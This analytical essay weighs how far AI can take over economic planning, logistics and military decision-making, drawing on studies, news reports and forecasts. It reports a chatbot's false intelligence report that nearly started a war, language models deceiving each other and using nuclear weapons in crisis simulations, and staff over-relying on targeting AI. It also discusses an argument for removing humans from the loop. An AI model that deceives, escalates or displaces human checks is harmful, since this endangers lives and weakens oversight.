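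Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who favored socialism, proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the prices of goods that ran short and lowering the prices of goods that piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for prices in under a second.

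For a simple economy, the calculation is now as easy as Lange claimed. Suppose a planner has a million products and knows how much of each product goes into making every other. The quantities to produce are then the solution of a million linear equations, and the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations:

(2/3) × (10⁶)³ ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

A 1967 computer performing a million operations a second would have needed about 21,000 years to complete the calculation. The fastest supercomputers today perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second and could in principle complete it in under a second. The actual problem is much harder because real production is not linear and recipes change constantly, but better AI and more chips keep making it easier.

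This answers the part of the problem that Hayek cared about least. He thought the main difficulty was that nobody could give the planner the necessary information. AI partly helps with this too. Sensors, online orders and company messages now record many facts that once only a foreman knew, and a model can learn from examples what nobody could put into rules. A planner's AI could even interview every foreman in the country each morning. Yet the agent in Stockholm did not know that its café had no stove, which any barista could have told it.

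Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure, because some knowledge of what customers want does not exist until firms try to sell them something. The Michigan tournament suggests that AI can predict part of the outcome. But nobody could tell whether the predictions were right until people had put money into the 30 projects. A planner who relied on AI predictions and stopped launching rival products would gradually lose the data needed to correct them.

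People may also lie to a planner. A planner might give 100 tons of steel to whichever factory reports the greater value per ton. If factory A could make $900 from each ton and factory B only $600, but B reports $1,000, then B gets the steel and the economy loses $300 a ton, or $30,000 in total. A better computer given the same false report would carry out the same wrong plan faster. Claudius had this weakness on a small scale. Anthropic reports that it believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name for the AI chief executive.

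In simple cases, economists can remove the incentive to lie by making the winner pay the value that the other factory reported. If B won by exaggerating, it would pay $900 a ton for steel worth $600 to it. This remedy brings back something very like a price. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private knowledge of what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, though an AI could shrink the problem by finding out what people are hiding. That would require a great deal of surveillance, and people who expect to be watched get better at hiding things.

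Finally, people disagree about what an economy is for. Suppose a central bank measures its failure as the squared miss on inflation plus λ times the squared miss on unemployment, where λ is the weight it gives unemployment. An AI correctly predicts that holding interest rates would leave inflation 2 points off target and unemployment 0.5 points off, while raising them would leave inflation 1 point off and unemployment 1.5 points off.

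| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold rates | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| Raise rates | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Better choice | Raise | Hold |

A saver who fears inflation may prefer the first weight, while a worker who fears losing her job may prefer the second, even though the AI's forecast is the same for both. An AI could describe the consequences of each weight more accurately than any economist, or suggest a compromise that neither side had considered, but somebody would still have to choose λ before the AI could set the interest rate.

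## Logistics

People mostly agree that logistics should deliver goods on time at low cost. They also find out within days or weeks whether a plan worked, so an AI has far more feedback to learn from than it would in setting interest rates. The work includes both planning, such as forecasting demand, ordering stock, choosing routes and rescheduling when something goes wrong, and physical tasks, such as driving, loading, picking items off shelves and delivering them. Machines are likely to take over planning first, because a company can copy a planning program to all its warehouses overnight but has to buy and maintain every truck and robot arm.

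### Planning before language models

A van can make 20 stops in about 2.4 billion billion different orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1). Neither a dispatcher nor software can compare them all, but software can find a very good route in seconds, and companies have used such programs for decades.

The best-known military example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the American military rushed into use in the winter of 1990–91, as it moved forces to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. A military transport plan is a huge database of which units and cargo have to travel, from where and by when. Planners edited the database in DART, entered the aircraft, ships and ports they had, and ran a simulation that showed which loads would arrive late. Then they changed the plan and ran it again. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART)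 Final Functional Description*, write that each round had often taken days and now took minutes. With the older systems, creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis lasted.

Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, call DART the first major operational use of AI by the military. They report that it cut the time needed to estimate whether a plan was feasible from four days to hours. DARPA, the defense research agency, paid for DART. Its director at the time, Victor Reis, said that within months the program had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI, though he had an interest in saying so.

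DART only checked plans that people had written, but a later program, the Barrel Allocator, assigned aircraft and crews itself. Requests usually exceeded the available aircraft, but a dispatcher could relax a requirement they knew was flexible and let the program try again. DARPA also funded two more ambitious air-planning projects, but Fikes and Garvey report that most of that work never entered service, largely because it did not fit the military's existing systems.

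Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024) reports that the US Air Force's transport command was still trying out AI planning software that year. A retired general whose company makes the software estimated that it takes five to ten minutes to do airlift calculations that could otherwise take hours or days.

Computers surpassed people at logistics calculations long ago, but people still do the work that depends on facts missing from the database, such as whether a deadline can slip. Language models could take over some of this work because they can read a supplier's email or ask a customer for the missing facts.

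### How small changes become large swings

Researchers have tested language models as supply chain managers in the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s that business schools still use. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up. The players cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments take about two weeks. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes costs $1. The team tries to minimize the total cost.

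In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. A simplified version shows how this increase grows as it moves up the chain. Orders travel instantly, and each player wants stock, including beer already on order, equal to the latest weekly order it has received. When customers start buying eight cases, the retailer orders eight to replace what it sold and four more to raise its stock from four to eight. The wholesaler treats this order for 12 as the new level of demand and orders 20, which is 12 to replace what it sold and eight to raise its stock from four to 12.

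| Orders placed by | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Distributor | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Factory (cases it starts brewing) | 4 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factory brews 68 cases, then nothing until week 7. The initial jump doubles at every stage. If players want c weeks of stock instead of one, the jump after n stages is:

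jump in customer demand × (1 + c)ⁿ

Suppose a beer retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each keep enough stock to cover three weeks of orders, which is reasonable when deliveries are slow. If customers start buying four more cases a week, the factory ends up brewing an extra 1,024. Economists call this growth in orders along the supply chain the bullwhip effect.

An agent could reduce the swings by basing its stock on what customers buy instead of on the orders it receives. If every player did so in the one-week version, first-week orders would be 12, 16, 20 and 24, and everyone would order 8 from week 2. The agent could also correct its stock gradually. If each player closed only a quarter of the gap each week, first-week orders would be 9, 10, 11 and 12, though stocks would stay low for a few weeks.

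It also has to remember what it has already ordered. A player who is four cases short and waits three weeks for delivery may order the missing four every week until they arrive, and so receive 12 cases instead of four.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles and compared them with teams of students at Georgia Tech. Earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well in the game as students. These are the costs over 20 weeks:

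| Player | Total cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 |
| Student teams, average | $3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 |
| Best student team | $696 |
| Small Qwen model with shared demand data and a spending limit | $652 |

The best setup's costs were 80% lower than the average student team's. A few teams with very high costs raise that average, even though it excludes one team whose costs reached $208,920. GPT-5 mini beat the average, but seven of the 11 remaining teams did better. Only the Qwen model, with help, beat the best students. That model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results, so it is unclear which one produced the score.

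The main weakness was unreliability. Long and colleagues repeated a 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand:

| Model | Average cost | Typical variation between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Variation here means the standard deviation as a share of the average. It grew from the retailer up to the factory and from week to week, much as in the bullwhip effect, and it persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking its most common answer did not help, because the model repeated the same mistakes. According to the study, the model lacked a sound ordering policy, since it overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked beer already on the way.

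A spending limit worked better, cutting the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. But the limit was twice total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance.

Training the model on the costs of the whole chain helped most. Training a separate model for each player on that player's own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training. Most real supply chains consist of separate companies that keep their costs secret, so the best result may be hard to reproduce outside a single large firm.

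The findings also depend on the setup. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported that the newest models overcame the bullwhip effect. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), however, language models ordered shortsightedly and reproduced the effect, although their decisions were steadier than people's. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) found that the agents' appetite for risk also affected the results.

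A company blog post, *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, reports that a chain run by Claude Opus 4.8 cost 2.6 times as much as those run by human teams over 32 weeks. At one point its factory ordered ten times what customers wanted. The post seems to describe a single run, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it shows that a model much stronger than GPT-5 mini can still fail badly when each agent sees only its own part of the chain.

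None of this shows that language models are better than the conventional ordering software they would replace in a large firm. A simple formula can play the Beer Game steadily. Agents would be more useful when a port closes or a supplier goes bankrupt, but the game includes no such events. Many companies have yet to benefit even from simpler AI. The consulting firm BCG, which sells advice on the subject, found in *AI's New Mandate in Supply Chains* that only about 30% of companies report measurable value from AI in planning.

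### Driverless trucks

For years, self-driving trucks seemed close to success but kept falling short, even though driving a known highway route looks easy to automate. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups. The American company Aurora finally began hauling freight without drivers on public roads in Texas in spring 2025.

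Aurora's trucks had covered more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* The total had been nearly 440,000 at the end of June. If it had only just passed 500,000 by October 8, the fleet averaged about 600 miles a day over that period, which is less than one trip on Aurora's longest route.

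Aurora's driverless freight route runs 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix and takes about 15 hours. Jacobs explains in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that American law lets a driver drive for 11 hours before resting for ten. A lone driver would therefore need more than 25 hours, although two drivers taking turns could keep going.

Early in 2026, only ten of Aurora's 30 trucks were fully driverless, and even those carried a human observer, who did not drive. The manufacturer Paccar had asked for an observer in its trucks. In July Aurora introduced a new truck from another manufacturer, International, that needs no observer, though a member of Aurora's roadside assistance team still rides in the back on some trips (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). When that truck was introduced, neither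 Paccar nor Volvo had fully approved running without an observer (FreightWaves, *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*). Volvo and its partners have since launched their own service in Texas (FleetOwner, 2026, *Autonomous notes*).

Regulators and unions also affect the pace. In August 2026, California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

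### Scoring the 2016 forecast

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027. As with HLMI, this meant driving them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used the machines. The small size of Aurora's fleet is therefore no evidence against the forecast.

Driverless trucks do not yet compete with conventional ones on cost. Aurora had $3 million in revenue in 2025 and lost $816 million, most of it presumably on development. Financial Express reports that companies expect the trucks to be competitive by 2028. If the companies are right, the forecast will have been about a year too early for highway driving on prepared routes.

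Nobody can yet tell whether self-driving trucks are safer than human-driven ones. Aurora claimed a perfect safety record early in 2026, but American trucks have fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Driving 500,000 miles without a fatal crash would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 170,000 miles. Even self-driving trucks many times as dangerous as human-driven ones would probably have had no fatal crash so far.

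Automating a trucker's whole job looks further away. Truckers also reverse into unfamiliar loading docks, secure cargo and deal with breakdowns, and Aurora's trucks can't yet sound their own horns. The same researchers' forecast for high-school essays came true years early, so their dates were too late for writing and too early for driving, but two forecasts are too few to prove a pattern.

### Warehouses and delivery drones

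Robots work more easily in warehouses than on roads because owners can design a warehouse around them. In July 2025 Amazon said it had installed its millionth robot. Most carry shelves or carts across floors that people stay off. Amazon also introduced an AI model that directs the robots' movements, and estimated that it would cut their travel time by 10%. Better planning can therefore make existing robots more productive.

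Picking up single items is hard to automate. In May 2025 Amazon said its robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. But a robot can look nearly perfect in a demonstration and still save little labor, because people have to sort out its failures. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 picks an hour and succeeds at 99% of them. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each of the ten failures, one worker can look after only three robots. At 99.9%, the same worker could look after 30.

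Delivery drones work well for small, urgent loads. Zipline, which began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, passed one million commercial deliveries in April 2024. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules that would let companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without a waiver for each operation. But a drone that carries two kilograms would need 10,000 flights to deliver a 20-ton truckload, so drones will mostly replace vans and couriers on the last part of a journey.

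### Why robots lag behind reasoning

Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, as Erdil argues in defense of his late dates for AGI. One practical reason is a shortage of data. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of how hard people grip the objects they handle. Robots also have to practice in real time. Developers can speed up practice with simulations, but a simulated cardboard box may not bend or slip like a real one.

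Mistakes are also more serious in logistics than in programming. A programmer can rerun faulty code in a few seconds, but a self-driving truck that brakes too late can crash. Developers therefore have to prepare for rare events, on which they have the least data.

People who expect a short lag reply that better AI would remove many of these obstacles by writing control software, building more accurate simulations, learning from ordinary video and designing cheaper robots. This is plausible, because software problems have caused much of the delay so far. If AI surpassed human experts at robotics research, progress could be far faster than it has been in trucking.

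Someone would still have to build the machines. Aurora planned to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and wants more than 30,000 by 2030. To get there in four years, its fleet would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year:

(30,000 ÷ 200)^(1/4) ≈ 3.5

That would still be only about 1% of the roughly three million tractor-trailers in the United States. The contractor that fits Aurora's equipment was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Smarter software could help design and run plants, but owners would still need time to build factories and replace trucks that still work.

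### Supplying an army under attack

Military supply is the hardest case because an enemy is trying to make the plan fail. DART's success is weak evidence that AI can handle this problem, since Iraq could do almost nothing to stop the ships and aircraft on their way to Saudi Arabia.

Suppose a convoy can take a short road, which gets 100 tons a day to the front, or a long road, which gets 80. The enemy can ambush one road each day, and an ambush destroys half the load. Ordinary routing software would choose the short road every time. An enemy who noticed would ambush it every day, and only 50 tons would arrive.

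The convoy does better by choosing at random. If it takes the short road with probability p, the average delivery is:

Ambush on the short road: 50p + 80(1 − p)

Ambush on the long road: 100p + 40(1 − p)

If the convoy takes the better road with probability 4/9, an average of about 67 tons a day gets through, whichever road the enemy chooses. The convoy should take the better road less than half the time because the enemy has more reason to ambush it.

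A computer can solve this problem instantly, but only if somebody knows the numbers. In war, planners may not know whether a bridge still stands or how many ambush teams are waiting. Units may stop reporting their remaining supplies because a radio signal would reveal their position. Berliner and colleagues expected even DART's users to need more accurate data once they could analyze plans faster.

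Losses also break the Beer Game's assumption that everything on order eventually arrives. A commander whose ammunition is late cannot tell whether the trucks are delayed or destroyed. If she orders again and they were only delayed, she gets twice what she needs while another unit runs short. Units that expect to receive half of what they request may also ask for double, and an AI that trusted those requests would magnify the error up the supply chain. A good supply officer knows which commanders exaggerate. An AI could learn this too, but it would have only a few weeks of confused records to learn from.

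Military logistics software has to run in the field. The U.S. Army's *How Data Analytics Will Improve Logistics Planning* reports that several of the Army's supply models are poorly suited to operational units because they are slow to set up and run, and need specialized software.

War could nevertheless speed up the automation of driving. A civilian regulator compares a driverless truck with a human driver on an ordinary highway, but a commander's alternative may be to send a soldier down a road under fire, so the army may accept a vehicle that gets stuck on one trip in ten if nobody is inside. By 2025 Ukrainian units were already using small ground vehicles to carry supplies to frontline positions, though people mostly steered them by remote control. Armies have a strong reason to let these vehicles steer themselves, because an enemy can cut off a remote driver by jamming the radio link.

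## Warfighting

Warfighting consists of four kinds of work, and AI has done much better at some than at others. Piloting and aiming means steering an aircraft, vehicle or missile and hitting a target. Battle management matches weapons to targets during the fighting. Staff planning comes earlier, when officers study the enemy, draw up target lists and write courses of action, the options they present to their commander. Command and strategy means deciding what to fight for, which risks to accept and when to stop. As in economic management, there is less evidence of how well AI makes the larger decisions, because it is harder to tell whether they were right.

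### Piloting and aiming

AI can already fly some aircraft as well as expert pilots under prepared conditions. In simulated dogfights held by DARPA in 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program always had its opponent's exact position, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practice.

DARPA then tested AI in real flight with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to switch the AI off. The flights show that AI can maneuver safely at close range, but they don't show that it outflies human pilots, because DARPA did not publish the score.

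In 2023 an autonomous racing drone built at the University of Zurich won 15 of its 25 races against three champion pilots, using only its own camera and sensors. It had practiced the course in simulation. The human pilots coped better with crashes and changes in lighting.

In Ukraine, AI mostly handles the end of an attack drone's flight. A soldier steers the small drone through a video link, which enemy jamming often breaks just before impact. With newer software, the soldier marks the target on the screen and the drone follows it without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a unit needs 15 drones at a 15% hit rate but only two at 75%.

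Soldiers still choose the targets, but TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, expects Ukraine to use more autonomous systems by the end of 2026. Such systems would immediately allow an army to fly more drones without training more pilots.

Recognizing targets has proved harder for AI than flying toward them. In 2024, US Army officials said that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the military's main AI targeting system. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Current software may do much better, but people who build such weapons still worry about target recognition. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said that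 an American strike on a school had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### Battle management

The best comparison of AI with human battle managers comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which began in 2025. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of its own personnel.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | September 2025 |
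| Main task | Choose weapons to strike given targets | Write courses of action for varied problems |
| Human staff | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options valid |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% valid for the best tool |

The DASH 2 times come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those times, the tools were about 400 times as fast as people per option, but a general on the project said some of the tools' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the tools were about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because human plans contain errors too.

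Checking the plans could become the slowest part of the work. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as with one tool in the experiment, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent a minute checking each plan would need five hours for each problem. The tools would have to rank their plans well enough that the officer could safely ignore most of them.

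In DASH 3, the best tool beat people on quality as well as speed. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes problems such as moving aircraft to other bases or finding a bomber's route past air defenses. The 97% result came from the best tool, and the Air Force did not publish an average for all the tools. One lieutenant who took part called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions".

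The test also favored the software. Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to solve problems involving space, naval operations and electronic warfare. They had to read about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. A staff working in its own field, with data it knew, would probably have scored well above 48%.

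A commander also needs only one good plan. If a staff offers three, and each independently has a 48% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is:

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%

That is much closer to 97%, provided that someone can tell which plan is valid. Validity is also a low standard, because it means only that a plan could work. Nobody tested the plans against an enemy who could react to them.

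Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing one of them instantly would shorten the whole process by only about 8%.

The Air Force has since combined more of the steps. In 2026 about 100 people spent two weeks in Las Vegas testing tools that recommend an action, list suitable weapons or aircraft, and add the support they need. Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?* reports that, by one squadron's estimate, the testers could go through a tasking process five or six times in the 50 to 60 minutes that a single run used to take. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, also reports faster decisions. This gain is far smaller than the 400-fold gain in DASH 2, but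 it covers more of the work, so it is a better guide to what a real headquarters might achieve.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, was the first in which the American military used AI to select targets on a large scale, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Maven began by classifying objects in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the project then pushed for a digital map of the whole battlefield with AI built in, a decision that divided his team.

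*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) reports that Maven made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it ten times faster again. Lacey writes that this speed made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One cannot tell from this total how many strikes hit the right target, or how many the military could have carried out without AI.

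Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, said another AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

### Staff planning

Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that the Pentagon's staff officers do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices. Canter, who has done this work himself, is confident that AI could take over much of it. He divides a typical job into five stages: a request arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyzes the problem, the officer writes a paper or plan, and someone follows it through.

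Software can handle a yearly report that always has the same format, but many strategic tasks are harder to automate because they arrive incomplete, often by word of mouth. Canter also warns against automating unevenly. If one office finishes its part in an hour and the next takes a week, the paper still takes a week and the two offices lose track of each other's work.

Access to AI is no longer the main obstacle. More than 1.3 million personnel have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and they entered tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user entered 3 to 14 prompts a month, as many as someone who had handed over a large part of a desk job to AI would enter in a morning.

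Even light use of AI can be dangerous. In spring 2026 an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence.

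CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says one of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

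In this case the AI only advised an analyst, and people made every later decision. But its guess reached them as a finished intelligence report, which officers normally trust, and the aircraft took off before anyone checked the source. Officials found the mistake as soon as they looked, so a routine check before the report circulated would probably have prevented the episode.

### The school in Minab

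In the worst known error of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026. Investigators reported that 123 children were killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were. In March, American officials told The Intercept (2026) that the military had used long-outdated coordinates and mistaken the school for part of a neighboring naval base.

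The school building in Minab had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images later showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation.

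Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the officials also blamed cuts to staff who work to protect civilians, and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

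Others blame people alone. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders thought the compound had probably been on a target list that officers compiled over decades, long before Maven. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, said that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

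In none of these accounts did an AI choose the school by itself. They differ on why nobody caught the error, and more than one explanation may be true. Some staff may have ignored warnings, while others assumed that the software would have warned them. That assumption can make a good tool harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer working alone catches 90% of outdated entries and the software catches 80%. If both check independently, they catch 98%. If the officer stops checking because the software does it, only 80% are caught, fewer than the officer would catch alone.

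### Command and strategy

Most of the evidence about AI at the highest level of warfighting comes from games. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a 2024 paper by Dear for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points to two Google DeepMind systems. AlphaStar mastered StarCraft II, a computer game in which players direct armies in real time without seeing the whole map. DeepNash mastered Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Both systems had to plan ahead with incomplete information, as generals do.

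But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the programs could play them millions of times. A military simulation contains thousands of guesses about how far a radar sees or when a battalion gives up. Dear acknowledges that small errors can add up as such models get larger. If a forecast multiplies 20 estimates together and each is 5% too favorable, the result is too favorable by a factor of:

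1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7

An AI that practiced in this simulation would learn strategies that win simulated wars but would lose real ones. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it practices with the real rules of chess.

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed, as human strategists do, but at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models may have treated the exercise as a game. Either way, the study shows that they can reason fluently about strategy, but it gives no reason to trust their choices.

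As with interest rates, people who agree on the predictions can still disagree about what to do. An AI might correctly predict that one plan would capture a city in a week and kill 2,000 civilians, and that another would take a month and kill 200 civilians, but lose the attacker 500 more soldiers than the first.

### When forecasters expect it

The few people who have dated AI's takeover of warfighting have different levels in mind.

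| Who | When | What they expect | Date | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petraeus | October 2026 | More autonomous unmanned systems in Ukraine | End of 2026 | Piloting and aiming |
| Petraeus | October 2026 | The beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" | About 2030 | Battle management |
| Petraeus | October 2026 | AI staff officers | About 2030 | Staff planning |
| Lacey | August 2026 | AI fully controls the decisive early engagements | After 2030, if AGI has arrived | Battle management |
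| Dear | 2024 | Machines lead in all decisions about war, within limits that people set | 2035–2050 | Up to command |
| Dear | 2024 | Nations no longer need people to create wealth or enlarge their armed forces (40%) | 2035–2050 | Piloting and aiming, mainly |

Petraeus describes a network in which sensors report to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement. He forecasts the "beginning" of such networks for 2030, so a few experimental units could fulfill his forecast. AI staff officers are even more plausible by then, because the DASH tools already do a small part of the job. Petraeus has an interest in the field as a partner in the investment firm KKR, though he also says the American military has yet to make some of the institutional changes it would need.

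Lacey, a military historian, makes a much stronger prediction, but it depends on AGI, which he defines as AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He estimates that AGI will arrive by 2035, a date he gets by doubling the longest wait forecast by four AI company leaders (Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Amodei). This is less cautious than it sounds, because the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

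Dear, who runs an AI company, attaches probabilities to many of his forecasts, including a 95% chance that AI will remain "the servant and not the master". People would set the aims and limits of a war and accept or reject the trade-offs that machines present to them, but fighting would move too fast for them to approve tactical decisions. He bases his dates partly on Metaculus forecasts from September 2024, which put weakly general AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032.

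Chinese officers have written about similar ideas for a decade under the name "intelligentized" warfare. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army academy, predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which people could no longer keep up with combat and would have to leave most decisions to machines. He gave no firm date. China's 2019 defense white paper placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon". The armed forces have official modernization goals for 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century, but none is a date for letting machines command. The Communist Party also insists on controlling the military, so it has a reason to be wary of handing command to software.

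### Does the side that waits for approval lose?

Lacey argues that any military that has people approve each action a machine takes ("in the loop"), or watch and intervene when needed ("on the loop"), will lose to one that does neither. This argument holds only if speed decides the fight, the machine's judgment is good enough, and the machine keeps receiving the data it needs.

An artillery duel shows when speed decides. Suppose two batteries spot each other at the same moment. Battery A's software fires after 10 seconds, while battery B waits two minutes for an officer's approval. If shells take one minute to arrive, A destroys B after 70 seconds, before B has fired. If they take three minutes, B's shells are already in the air when A's land, and both batteries are lost. The slower side gets its shot off if:

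its own delay < the enemy's delay + the flight time of the enemy's shells

The premise holds best for missile defense. A sea-skimming missile may appear over the horizon only 25 kilometers from a ship, and at 300 meters a second it arrives in about 80 seconds. Since around 1980, navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically.

Speed matters far less when the target is a building. The compound in Minab could not have escaped during another day of checking. Lacey could reply that the pace of the whole campaign matters, because an enemy who survives the first day can disperse and strike back. The Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, but half an hour of human review for each would have taken only about 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A large military has enough people for that, and it could have done much of the work before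 the war began.

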